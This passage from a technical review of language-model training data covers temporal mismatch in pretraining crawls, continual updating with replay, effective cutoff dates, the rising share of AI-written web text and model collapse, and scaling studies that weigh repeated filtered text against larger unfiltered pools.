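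Each year separating the pretraining text from the test lowered the score by 0.41 points on average. The drop per year was 0.73 points for summarizing news and 0.59 for identifying which outlet published an article, but only 0.28 and 0.23 for the two Twitter tasks and 0.23 for the science task. The table shows accuracy at identifying outlets when the fine-tuning examples came from the same year as the test.

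| Pretraining text collected up to | 2010 articles | 2012 articles | 2014 articles | 2016 articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 93.7 | 94.6 | 90.8 | 87.6 |
| 2016 | 93.8 | 93.9 | 92.8 | 89.6 |
| 2019 | 92.9 | 90.5 | 90.6 | 84.8 |
| 2022 | 90.5 | 90.4 | 89.3 | 86.1 |

The differences remained even though every model in a column was fine-tuned on the same examples, from the right year. Fine-tuning on examples from the wrong year did 2.84 points of damage per year, about seven times as much as pretraining on text from the wrong year. A developer who needs a model for one task on recent material would therefore gain more from recent examples of that task than from newer pretraining text, but recent examples do not fully make up for old pretraining text.

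Models trained on the 2022 text did worse than models trained on the 2013 text on articles from every year in the table. One reason is that a new crawl contains relatively little about the past. Longpre and colleagues counted how often each year appears in the four versions and found many mentions of the year of collection, but the number of mentions dropped quickly for years about five years earlier. A model trained on the 2022 version therefore saw less text about the people and events of 2012 than one trained on the 2013 version. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so newer pages replaced older ones.

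The newer crawls also scored lower on the study's quality classifier, so the 2022 text might simply have been worse. The results for predicting political affiliation from tweets are evidence against this. After fine-tuning on tweets from 2020 and 2021, the model pretrained on 2022 text did better than the one pretrained on 2013 text on tweets from 2021 (93.8% against 91.9%), but worse on tweets from 2012 (47.2% against 53.6%). Over all five tasks, scores fell more steeply when the pretraining text was too old than when it was too new.

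The link between mismatch and lower scores was statistically significant for all five tasks, but the scores come from only four pretraining runs. In models with 20 million parameters, scores fell by an average of 0.08 points per year of mismatch. Longpre and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity to use subtle signs of when a text was written. The experiments tested only two model sizes, which is too few to predict the effect in today's much larger models.

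### Updating a model with each new crawl

Training a new model from scratch whenever the web changes is expensive, so developers would like to update an existing one. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) simulated eleven years of such updates in *TiC-LM*, using 114 monthly releases of Common Crawl from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 110 billion tokens from the first release, then continued training it on the other 113 in order. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, one roughly every two years, each on all the releases available by then.

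The table gives each method's loss relative to a model trained from scratch on all the crawls up to July 2024. Lower is better, and a difference of 0.08 means a perplexity about 8% higher.

| Method | Total training tokens | Text from the latest month | Text from earlier months | Text from later months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates with new text only | 440 billion | −0.011 | 0.082 | 0.145 |
| Updates with half old text and a falling learning rate | 440 billion | 0.016 | −0.002 | 0.154 |
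| New model every two years | 1,160 billion | 0.037 | −0.003 | 0.163 |

When trained only on new text, the model became very good at predicting the current month's pages but worse at predicting old ones. Filling half of each update with text from earlier months (replay) prevented nearly all of this forgetting when the team also lowered the peak learning rate over time. The updated model then matched the series of new models on old text and beat it on recent text, with 2.6 times less compute. Giving every past month an equal share of each update worked less well, because after a hundred months hardly any of the text in an update was new.

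The best share of old text depends on the subject. Replaying old text improved predictions of answers on a mathematics forum and of the manual for NumPy, a programming library that goes back to 1995. It worsened predictions of Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and of the manual for PyTorch, a library released in 2016. Pages from before 2016 could not mention PyTorch, so replaying them used tokens that could have gone to relevant text.

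The experiment also gives a rough measure of how fast sources become outdated. Without replay, the loss on news was 0.10 higher for months after the update than for the month of the update. For Wikipedia pages, the difference was 0.04. Models also often predicted names in Wikipedia articles best several years after training on the crawl from the same date as the articles, which suggests that later pages keep repeating established facts. A model trained without an old crawl may therefore miss fewer facts than its loss on old pages implies.

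Scores on general benchmarks differed little. On the Core benchmarks, the final model scored 49.6 with new text only and 50.1 with half old text, compared with 50.6 for the model trained from scratch in 2024. Li, Armandpour and colleagues measured performance on the dated material only by loss, because accuracy scores were too noisy for models of this size. Their results are good evidence of how well the models predict text of different ages, but weaker evidence of how well they answer questions about recent events.

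### Why the stated cutoff date can mislead

Developers usually announce a cutoff date, after which a model has no training text. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) distinguish this from a model's effective cutoff for a source, which is the date of the version the model predicts best. To find it for Wikipedia, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited articles from April 2016 to April 2023, measured each model's perplexity on every version, and looked for the month with the lowest average.

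The training text of RedPajama, an open model, included a Wikipedia download from March 2023, but the model best predicted the articles as they stood in mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training text for the reason and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023.

Old versions of an article can get into new crawls through copies that nobody updates. Suppose a fan site copied the Wikipedia article on a football club in 2018. A crawler that visits the site in 2023 saves the 2018 text under a 2023 date, and the next month's crawl may save it again. Removing duplicates should leave one copy, but Cheng and colleagues found copies that had survived because of slight differences in spacing or citation numbers. The old versions then outnumber the single up-to-date one from the official Wikipedia download.

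Excluding the original site does not solve the problem, because other sites copy its articles. RefinedWeb excludes wikipedia.org, yet a model trained only on that dataset best matched Wikipedia as of about January 2020. The Pile's developers did better by repeating their March 2020 Wikipedia download three times. Models trained on the Pile closely matched Wikipedia as of that month, and when researchers removed the repeats, the effective cutoff moved earlier. Developers can therefore make a model more current by repeating the newest version of a text.

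For *New York Times* articles, the effective cutoffs of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested matched the crawl dates, because publishers seldom rewrite news articles. The gap mainly affects sources that people revise, such as encyclopedias, laws and software manuals. A user who asks about tax rules could get the 2022 version from a model with a 2023 cutoff.

### Learning from fresh text and looking it up

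A developer can train a model on fresh text, which changes the model's parameters, or use look-up, in which a program searches for relevant text when a user asks a question and adds it to the model's input. Look-up leaves the parameters unchanged, and the text can be minutes old.

Live social media and news are valuable mainly as sources that a model can search when it answers a question. If a user asks whether a train line is running this morning, passengers' posts could provide the answer, but no training run could finish in time to include them. Even GPT-6 Astra, which went on sale only four weeks after OpenAI last collected data for it, would have missed the events of those four weeks. In the experiments with invented facts, models also needed many exposures to store a fact, and a breaking story may appear on only a few pages at first.

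Training on text that is a few weeks newer probably adds little. At 0.41 points per year, text that is one month newer would add about 0.03 points on the tasks in Longpre's study. Those tasks did not test knowledge of new events, so the figure leaves out the main reason for wanting recent text. Looking things up in a live feed serves that purpose better than training on it, although none of these studies compared the two. A company that pays for a live feed is therefore paying largely for the ability to answer questions about the present.

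The two uses also support each other. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test for finding models' real cutoff dates, warns that models with search may fail to recognize that a question depends on the date or retrieve incomplete results. For example, a model trained on years-old text may not recognize a new product name, and so may answer without searching. Fairly recent training text could reduce such mistakes, though it cannot replace search.

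### How much of the web AI writes

Fresh web pages collected in 2026 include a lot of text that earlier models wrote or edited. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 releases of Common Crawl between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained text written or edited by AI by August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then.

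AI-text detectors sometimes flag human writing or miss AI writing. Visokay and colleagues used two detectors and estimated their error rates from labeled texts and from web crawls made before 2022, when almost every flag must have been a false alarm. They then corrected the results separately for different languages and kinds of site.

In a Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI authorship in 10% of English pages from July 2026, much lower than the 33% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English-only pages. The table compares the two studies by type of web address. The first column covers all languages in August 2026, and the second covers English pages from the first half of 2026 and July.

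| Address | Visokay and colleagues | Bestvater and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 0.8% |

Both teams used the same detector, Open Pangram, so the gap must come from how they used it. Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text and adjusted for AI text that the detectors missed. Bestvater and colleagues set no minimum length, analyzed all the text on each page, and reported the unadjusted share of pages flagged. Menus and very short pages may have hidden some AI writing in their sample. The total is quite uncertain, but both studies found rapid growth and the same order among the four types of address.

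The share is higher among new pages. In the July 2026 sample, 35% of the pages dated after the release of ChatGPT showed signs of AI authorship, though Pew Research Center could find a publication date for only 10% to 15% of pages in a typical crawl. Graphite, a search marketing firm, estimates that 49.9% of the English articles published in early 2026 were written mainly by AI, according to Search Engine Journal. Graphite's figure had been roughly stable for a year, but AI's share of the whole web can keep rising as new pages join or replace old ones.

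AI text is also unevenly spread across sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, a score based on how many well-linked sites link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top group, which includes the Internet Archive and the European Union's site, and on 27.5% of pages in the bottom group, which is made up of small businesses, local organizations and personal sites. The two lowest groups accounted for almost four-fifths of the growth in AI text. Small sites probably supply much of the everyday knowledge that models get from the web, so a developer who drops them to avoid AI text would lose some of that knowledge.

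Existing quality filters may not help much either. The rewriting experiment by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz suggests that a filter could even favor polished AI text over the human original.

### Model collapse

Researchers worry about AI text in training data partly because of model collapse, in which each generation of models trains on the output of the one before and gradually loses information about the original text. Rare material disappears first. A small example shows why:

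1. People have written 100 pages on fixing a dripping tap. Ninety recommend a new washer, nine a new cartridge, and one recommends removing limescale.
2. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new pages, choosing the advice for each page at random. The chance that none of them mentions limescale is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.
3. The next model trains only on the new pages. If limescale is missing from them, no later model can recover it. If it has survived, it may disappear in the next round.
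4. After enough rounds, all 100 pages give the same advice. There is a 90% chance that this is the washer, because each answer's chance of being the last one left equals its original share.

This model makes no mistakes, and the loss comes entirely from chance in a limited sample. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call this statistical approximation error in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Real models add two more kinds of error, because they cannot represent every pattern in the text and because training is imperfect. These errors lead them to produce statements that no human page contained, and later models learn from those statements.

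The team tested this on OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. Fine-tuning it on Wikipedia articles lowered its perplexity on similar articles from 115 to 34. The fine-tuned model then generated a new dataset of the same size by continuing each 64-token passage of the original, and the team trained the next model on that dataset. Perplexity on real articles rose over the generations when the team kept none of the original articles in the training data, but the damage was minor when they kept a random 10%.

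The procedure probably exaggerated the loss of variety because the team generated text with beam search, which favors highly probable continuations and so tends to leave out unusual ones. The team also fine-tuned a very small model, whereas the concern is mainly about pretraining large ones.

### Whether keeping human text prevents collapse

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't discard old web pages when new ones appear. They trained series of models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. After each round, the latest model wrote as many stories as the original set contained. One version of the experiment replaced the previous stories with the new ones, and the other kept both.

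The loss on test stories rose with every generation when new stories replaced old ones, but stayed level or fell when new stories were added to the old ones. Adding stories also gives later models more text, so the team ran a control in which the training set grew at the same rate but contained only the latest model's stories. Loss still rose, though more slowly. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-2 models trained on growing sets of purely synthetic documents, so more AI text does not make up for losing the original text.

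In the tap example, accumulation keeps the page on limescale in every training set. If no new page mentions limescale, the page's share may fall to one in 200 and then one in 300, but a later model can still learn from it.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also analyzed a simple case in which each model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. The error that generation *i* adds is proportional to

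- 1 if new data replace the old,
- 1/*i* if new data replace the old but the set keeps growing,
- 1/*i*² if data accumulate.

With accumulation, the new batch at generation *i* is about 1/*i* of the data, so its noise moves the fitted line by about 1/*i* and adds about 1/*i*² to the squared error. After 100 generations the three totals are 100, about 5.2 and about 1.6. The first two keep growing without limit, while the third never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

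GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories used as "human" text in the language experiment. This doesn't undermine the comparison, which only required a fixed original, but it's unclear how well the result applies to human writing, which is far more varied. In a similar test with images of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but didn't completely stop it.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic. It analyzes simplified models and finds that mixing in real data does not generally prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero, and that larger models can degrade more when the synthetic text differs a lot from the real text. The two sides disagree partly because they define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether errors keep growing from one generation to the next, while *Strong Model Collapse* compares a mixture with the same amount of purely real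 data. A mixture can be worse than real data alone without its errors growing each generation. *Position* (2025), a paper on this confusion, notes that when synthetic data accumulate, the share of real data falls toward zero but the error remains limited.

Later work mostly supports the view that the supply of human text determines whether models collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) reviews proofs for many types of statistical model and concludes that collapse tends to occur when training includes too little natural data. However, these proofs cover systems much simpler than language models.

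### Tests closer to real training

In a single round of training, the effect of synthetic text depends on its kind. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that some kinds, mixed with natural text in the right proportion, can improve a model substantially, even though synthetic text contains a narrower range of word sequences. Textbook-style synthetic text, by contrast, produced some of the patterns predicted by the theory of model collapse. Developers choose synthetic training text for a purpose, so these results are weaker evidence about the AI-written pages that a crawler finds.

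Repeated rounds of training on synthetic text are riskier. In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues tested them in continual pretraining and found that accuracy consistently dropped when the synthetic share was high. Selecting the synthetic text realistically only partly reduced the drop.

The AI share of web pages, about 24%, is still far below the 100% that caused the worst results. People also choose, correct and add facts to much of the AI text they publish, which the laboratory experiments leave out. Developers who train on all past crawls keep the older human text, as in the accumulation experiments. Updating a model with only the newest pages is riskier, because AI may have helped write a third or more of them. Replaying older text, which prevents forgetting, would also reduce this risk. If half of an update came from crawls made before ChatGPT,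 the AI share would fall from about 24% to 12%.

The more likely harm at present is to rare knowledge and accuracy. If many sites publish the same model's mistake, the error is consistent across them, and in Krestnikov's experiment consistent errors were harder for a model to reject than scattered ones. None of these studies has measured the effect directly by training otherwise identical models with and without the AI-written pages in a recent crawl. The *TiC-LM* crawls end in July 2024, when the AI-written share was less than half of what it is now, so fresh text from a 2026 crawl may help less than it did in that experiment.

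## Scaling studies of when volume overtakes quality

Strict filters left enough good text for most of the filtering experiments, but they can leave too little for a large training run. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) points out that the filters behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM remove about 90% of the data, which makes them less suitable for runs as long as the 15 trillion tokens of Meta's Llama 3.1. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens, so a run of that length would have to go through it about four times. A looser filter would supply more new text, but of lower average quality.

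This shortage will probably get worse. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year, while web text grows by only 3%.

### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some of them for hundreds of epochs. They assumed that each repetition of a text is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Adding up the value of all the passes gives, to a good approximation,

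D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)),

where *U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of repetitions (epochs minus one), and D′ is the number of fresh tokens that would be worth as much. The constant R* controls how quickly the value fades. Fitting the formula to 182 training runs gave R* = 15.39, which means that each repetition is worth about 6% less than the last.

Suppose a developer has 1 trillion unique tokens:

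- Four epochs (*R* = 3) are worth 1 + 15.39 × (1 − e^(−3/15.39)) ≈ 3.73 trillion fresh tokens, or 93% of the 4 trillion tokens the model processes.
- Forty epochs (*R* = 39) are worth about 15.2 trillion fresh tokens, or 38% of the 40 trillion the model processes.

Ten times the compute therefore gives only about four times the effective data. The fortieth pass adds about 8% as much effective data as the first, and no number of passes can be worth more than 16.4 trillion fresh tokens. The measurements support the formula well when the number of passes is small. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion.

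By this formula, strict filtering still leaves enough data for quite large training runs. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 20 trillion tokens by the usual rule of thumb. That is just over five epochs of DCLM-Baseline, which would be worth about 18 trillion fresh tokens. However, developers often train on far more tokens than the rule suggests, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. DCLM-Baseline can never be worth more than about 62 trillion fresh tokens, however many times it is repeated. At 600 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Mohri and colleagues take from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4, that is enough to train a model with only about 100 billion parameters.

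Muennighoff and colleagues also tested other ways to train models when text is limited. Replacing up to half of the text with Python code did not lower scores on language tasks. Removing duplicates from C4, which is already fairly clean, and then repeating the remainder four times brought no benefit on their tests, so they recommend filtering only noisy datasets.

### When repetition does harm

In the formula, extra epochs can be useless but never harmful, and Muennighoff and colleagues excluded runs in which the loss had risen when they fitted it. When Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens, either too many epochs or too many parameters made the loss rise. They countered this with much stronger weight decay, which pulls the parameters toward zero during training and makes it harder for a model to memorize exact passages. With up to 30 times the usual weight decay, larger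 models always did better, and the best number of epochs was 16 for a model with 300 million parameters and 8 for one with 1.4 billion.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition directly, by comparing each run on repeated text with runs of the same model on fresh text. A second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about

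2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs,

where *D* is the total number of training tokens and *N* is the number of parameters. This comes to between 5 and 6 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and between 10 and 11 at 300. The formula from 2023 would put the same point at about 25 epochs, so it may be too optimistic about heavy repetition. But Chai and Xiong used the same training recipe throughout, and stronger weight decay might have preserved more of the value.

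They also explain why earlier studies disagreed about large models. When the amount of text is fixed, larger models overfit sooner, and the best number of epochs dropped from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of text grows along with the model, the best number of epochs hardly changes.

Developers can repeat a small source, such as an encyclopedia, far more often than a whole web crawl if the rest of the training mixture is new. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models on mixtures of scarce text, such as German or mathematics, and plentiful web text. They could repeat the scarce text 15 to 20 times before the models became worse at predicting similar text. They found that the best number of repetitions depends on the amount of scarce text,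 but *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports almost no such dependence for code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medical text.

### Filters that loosen as compute grows

If good text loses value with each repetition, new text of lower quality must eventually become more useful. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* with models that learn to match images with captions. They used a popular filter to select the 10% of 128 million image-caption pairs whose captions fit best. After 128 million training examples, including repeats, the model trained on the filtered pairs was 7.5 points more accurate than the one trained on the unfiltered data. After about 450 million examples, the model trained on unfiltered data was more accurate. By then the other model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times.

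The best cut-off moved in the same direction. With a budget of 32 million examples, keeping the top 10% to 20% of pairs worked best, and keeping the top 40% worked worst. At 640 million examples, the order was reversed.

Goyal and colleagues describe a model's error after *n* examples as

y = a × n^b + d,

where *b* is negative, and a more negative *b* means more useful data. They assume that *b* shrinks toward zero by a constant factor with each repetition. A small, clean dataset then starts with a steep improvement that soon flattens, while a large, mixed one improves more slowly but for longer. The 35 repetitions are not a guide for language models, because these image models learn by comparing every pair in a batch with every other, so a larger pool yields disproportionately more comparisons.

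Sedova and colleagues found a similar shift with text. They scored web pages with the DCLM classifier and trained models on mixtures of ordinary web text and a high-scoring selection, ranging from the top 1% (26 million tokens) to the top 20% (about a billion). The top 5% worked best up to about 5 billion training tokens, and the top 10% worked best after that. At 30 billion tokens, the top 10% gave a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1%. The models were tested on the classifier's own set of trusted examples, which should favor strict filtering. This makes the looser filter's advantage convincing at this small scale.

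This cost of strict filtering comes on top of the one that Gao found with the amount of text held constant.

### Evidence for repeating good text

A strictly filtered dataset can still beat a larger one if its text is good enough to make up for the repetition. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared DCLM-Baseline with the version of RefinedWeb it was filtered from, which is ten times as large. The paper found that training for ten epochs on the smaller dataset beat training for one epoch on the larger one at several levels of compute, as long as the weight decay was raised.

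The table gives scores on the Core benchmarks for models with 12.6 billion parameters, each trained on 252 billion tokens in total from DCLM-Baseline.

| Epochs | Unique tokens (billions) | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 126 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 50 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 25 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

Training for ten epochs lost 6.1 points with the usual weight decay but only 2.7 with twice as much, and the filtered text's better quality more than made up for the smaller loss. Fang and colleagues suggest increasing weight decay roughly with the square root of the number of epochs. But if text were much scarcer than compute, they would expect a few epochs of RefinedWeb to beat a very large number of epochs of DCLM-Baseline.

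The choice between quality and volume is more pressing in languages with less text than English. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) used three classifiers to sort 500 million German web pages by coherence, information and educational value, and called the pages that passed all three the "dense core". They trained 350-million-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from each selection and averaged the results of six benchmarks.

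| German text | Unique tokens (billions) | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages | 100 | 1.0 | 34.4 |
| Coherent pages | 100 | 1.0 | 36.5 |
| Informative pages | 65 | 1.5 | 38.0 |
| Educational pages | 33 | 3.0 | 38.6 |
| Dense core | 28 | 3.6 | 39.2 |
| Another team's strict selection | 21 | 4.8 | 33.1 |

The dense core beat random pages by 4.9 points, and by 5.1 points in models with 1 billion parameters. It stayed ahead when the team doubled training to 200 billion tokens, or 7.2 passes through the core, even though the model trained on random pages was still getting new ones. Removing only incoherent pages brought over two-fifths of the gain without any repetition. But in the last row, a strict selection by a different team did worse than random pages. Aynetdinov and colleagues attribute this to the weaker models that rated its pages. Those pages were also short, averaging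 296 tokens against 1,150 in the dense core.

These results are consistent with the evidence on overfitting. The small German models trained on about 290 to 570 tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong's measurements suggest that in this range, repeated text keeps more than half its value for at least ten epochs. Aynetdinov and colleagues stopped at 7.2 epochs, so they did not test the conditions under which repeated text loses much of its value.

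### Training on the unfiltered web

Mohri and colleagues tested the opposite extreme, with no filter and as much training as each dataset could use, to find which dataset gives the lowest loss if compute doesn't matter. Nobody can train for many epochs on all of Common Crawl, so they drew random samples, called pools, of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from a 240-trillion-token collection of pre-2023 pages. Filtering shrinks a pool by the same proportion as it would shrink the full crawl, so the experiment reproduces the shortage of filtered text on a small scale.

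For the smallest pool, they compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions. Three apply a single rule, and two are full filtering recipes. The last column is calculated from the shares.

| Version of the pool | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100% | 670 |
| Pages with at least two common English words | 50.4% | 338 |
| Pages without much repetition | 45.3% | 304 |
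| Pages classified as English | 28.2% | 189 |
| RefinedWeb rules | 13% | 87 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% | 14 |

The team did a separate training run for every combination of version, model size and training length, and tuned the weight decay. They measured the average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of synthetic educational texts.

The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did best on filtered text. Even after 100 billion training tokens, the unfiltered pool showed no sign of catching up with the four looser filters. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered pool started behind but eventually beat all five filtered versions, and larger models reached that point sooner. Mohri and colleagues also tested whether DCLM-Baseline had lost only because it had just 14 million tokens. They gave it 100 million, more than the RefinedWeb version had, and it still lost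 to the unfiltered pool.

They then increased the size of the pool and compared the unfiltered text only with the RefinedWeb version. The table shows when a 1-billion-parameter model began to do better when trained on the unfiltered text. The last two columns are calculated from the approximate number of epochs.

| Pool (tokens) | Epochs before unfiltered text wins | Total training tokens | Compute (FLOPs) |
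|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million | about 1 | 0.7 billion | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2 billion | about 3 | 6 billion | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10 billion | about 10 | 100 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ |

A pool 15 times as large needed about 150 times as much training before unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text. A larger pool therefore also needs a larger model. A model with 80 million parameters eventually did better on unfiltered text from the smallest pool, but it apparently never would on the 10-billion-token pool.

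Too little weight decay during training may have favored the unfiltered text. Mohri and colleagues tuned weight decay between 0.1 and 0.5, but Kim and colleagues found that the best values were 0.8 to 3.2 for models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters trained on 200 million tokens. Three of the five filtered versions of the smallest pool had fewer than 200 million tokens, so they probably needed more weight decay than they got. The unfiltered pool may also have had too little, but it needed fewer repeats. Stronger weight decay might move the crossing points or remove some of them.

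#### Adding shuffled words and random strings

To see how much junk a model can tolerate, the team added two kinds to the 670-million-token pool. The first was text made from 10,000 invented words of three to eight random letters. The second was extra web pages with their words shuffled, in amounts up to eight times the size of the pool.

Both kinds made the smallest model worse, and the damage shrank as the models grew. At 330 million parameters, the models trained with shuffled pages overtook the model trained on the clean pool after about 11 billion training tokens, except at the highest noise level. Mohri and colleagues expect the model with the most noise to overtake the clean-pool model too with longer training. The shuffled pages were not in the original pool, so they gave the models new information about which words appear together.

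The shuffled pages had one lasting drawback. The advantage disappeared when the team measured loss only on the first token of each document, because a model can't detect shuffling before it has processed any of the page.

The invented words contain no such information, but adding an amount equal to 20% of the pool slightly improved the results. Mohri and colleagues suggest that the words may act as regularization, making it harder for the model to memorize the pool, or that they may help because they resemble real text in their word lengths and spaces. If ordinary junk pages help in the same way, part of the benefit of unfiltered text is unrelated to the pages' content, and a developer might get it more easily from stronger weight decay.

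#### Why a large model can tolerate junk

Mohri and colleagues prove a theorem about a much simpler model that behaves in a similar way. It predicts a list of output numbers by multiplying a list of input numbers by a matrix. Its capacity is the rank *r* of the matrix, which is the number of independent patterns it can represent. The training examples come from several tasks, each with one pattern to learn. The theorem assumes that the inputs of different tasks never overlap, so the input always reveals which task it belongs to. The lowest error the model can reach is then

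σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + σ²ρ + noise,

where ρ is the number of patterns in the data and the σ values, from largest to smallest, measure how much each one contributes.

Suppose useful text contributes a pattern with σ² = 4, while junk is more common and contributes one with σ² = 9. A model that can learn only one pattern reduces its total error most by learning the junk, which leaves an error of 4 on the useful text. A model that can learn two patterns learns both, and the junk no longer does any harm. This resembles the competition for storage in the experiments with invented biographies.

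The theorem only illustrates a possible explanation, because it assumes unlimited examples and a model that is a single matrix, which a language model is not. Its most important assumption is about separate inputs. A model can learn to treat shuffled text differently because it looks different, but extra capacity doesn't help if two similar pages give different capitals for France.

For such contradictions, Mohri and colleagues derive a second result. Let *p* be the share of correct answers among the training passages most similar to a question. If a filter keeps a fraction *c* of the correct passages and a fraction *w* of the wrong ones, it reduces the loss on the question by

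−ln(p + (1 − p) × w/c).

The filter helps only if the share of wrong passages it keeps (*w*) is smaller than the share of correct ones it keeps (*c*). If it keeps 50% of the correct passages and 10% of the wrong ones, the gain is 0.51 when half the passages were correct before filtering, but only 0.08 when 90% were. A very strict filter may remove every correct passage about an obscure subject and make the model worse.

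To estimate *p*, the team searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions from MMLU and had GPT-5 mini classify them. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it. In astronomy, the averages were 2.03 and 0.14. In both subjects, more than 90% of the pages that took a position were right, so a filter would have few wrong pages to remove. However, the team chose subjects with rare keywords, and pages about popular myths or politics may contain many more errors.

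### The projection to all of Common Crawl

Mohri and colleagues used the crossing points to estimate how much compute it would take for the full 240 trillion tokens to beat the RefinedWeb version. They got about 10³⁰ FLOPs whether they assumed 600 training tokens per parameter or four epochs.

The two estimates describe very different training runs. Under the usual compute formula, 600 tokens per parameter would mean a model with about 17 trillion parameters and about 42 epochs of the entire crawl, while four epochs would mean about 170 trillion parameters. The two methods' agreement on compute is reassuring, but they are not independent evidence because they use the same small experiments.

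Mohri and colleagues cite a 2025 figure of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs for the largest training runs. The projected run would use 2,000 times as much compute, or about 10³⁰ FLOPs. If compute kept growing fourfold each year, developers would reach that scale in about five and a half years, around 2031. The paper also cites a forecast of 10²⁹ FLOPs by 2030, a tenth of what the projected run would use. The projection therefore gives developers little reason to stop filtering now.

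It is also a very long extrapolation. The full crawl is 24,000 times as large as the largest pool in the experiments, and the compute is more than a billion times what the 1-billion-parameter model needed at that pool size. Any curvature that the small experiments missed could change the answer by several powers of ten.

Duplicates are a specific reason to expect such a change, because a small random sample of the web contains few copies of the same page, while the full crawl contains many. Fang and colleagues found that near-duplicates made up 33% of a version of DCLM-Baseline, but 83% when they built it from 20 times as much of the crawl. The full 240 trillion tokens therefore include much less new text than the experiments imply, and one pass over them repeats many pages. In another of their tests, keeping the natural level of duplication lowered the Core score from 44.4 to 34.1. Mohri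 and colleagues acknowledge that duplicates become more common in larger samples, but don't expect this to change their general conclusions.

The measurements have other limits. Loss was the main measure, and results on three easy benchmarks showed roughly the same trends but with much more noise. Strict filters often do better on exam questions than on loss, so a test based on MMLU might put the crossing point later. The projection also covers only one filter, and a looser one would keep more text and might stay ahead for longer. The pages date from before ChatGPT had much effect on the web, and a current crawl has far more AI-written text.

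### Other tests of the trade-off

*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) comes closest to an independent check, with experiments on five mixtures of DCLM-Baseline and the unfiltered pool it came from. At the same level of repetition, a larger share of unfiltered text made the models worse. But training on unfiltered text without repeats worked better than repeating the 2% of web text that strict filtering keeps, which supports Mohri and colleagues. A developer short of text would probably do better than either by using a moderately strict filter and repeating the text a moderate number of times.

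The same paper found that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, overfit more to repeated data than ordinary models. Mohri and colleagues tested only ordinary models, but many of the largest current models use mixture-of-experts designs. These models may benefit from looser filters at lower levels of compute than the projection suggests, unless they are also more sensitive to junk.

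Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained over 2,000 models with up to 8 billion parameters on 23 versions of Common Crawl text. The ranking of the versions changed with scale and with whether compute or text was the limiting factor. They warn that choosing a dataset from small experiments alone is often misleading. The high correlations between small and large experiments in *DataComp-LM* are consistent with this, because those models had plenty of text at every scale.

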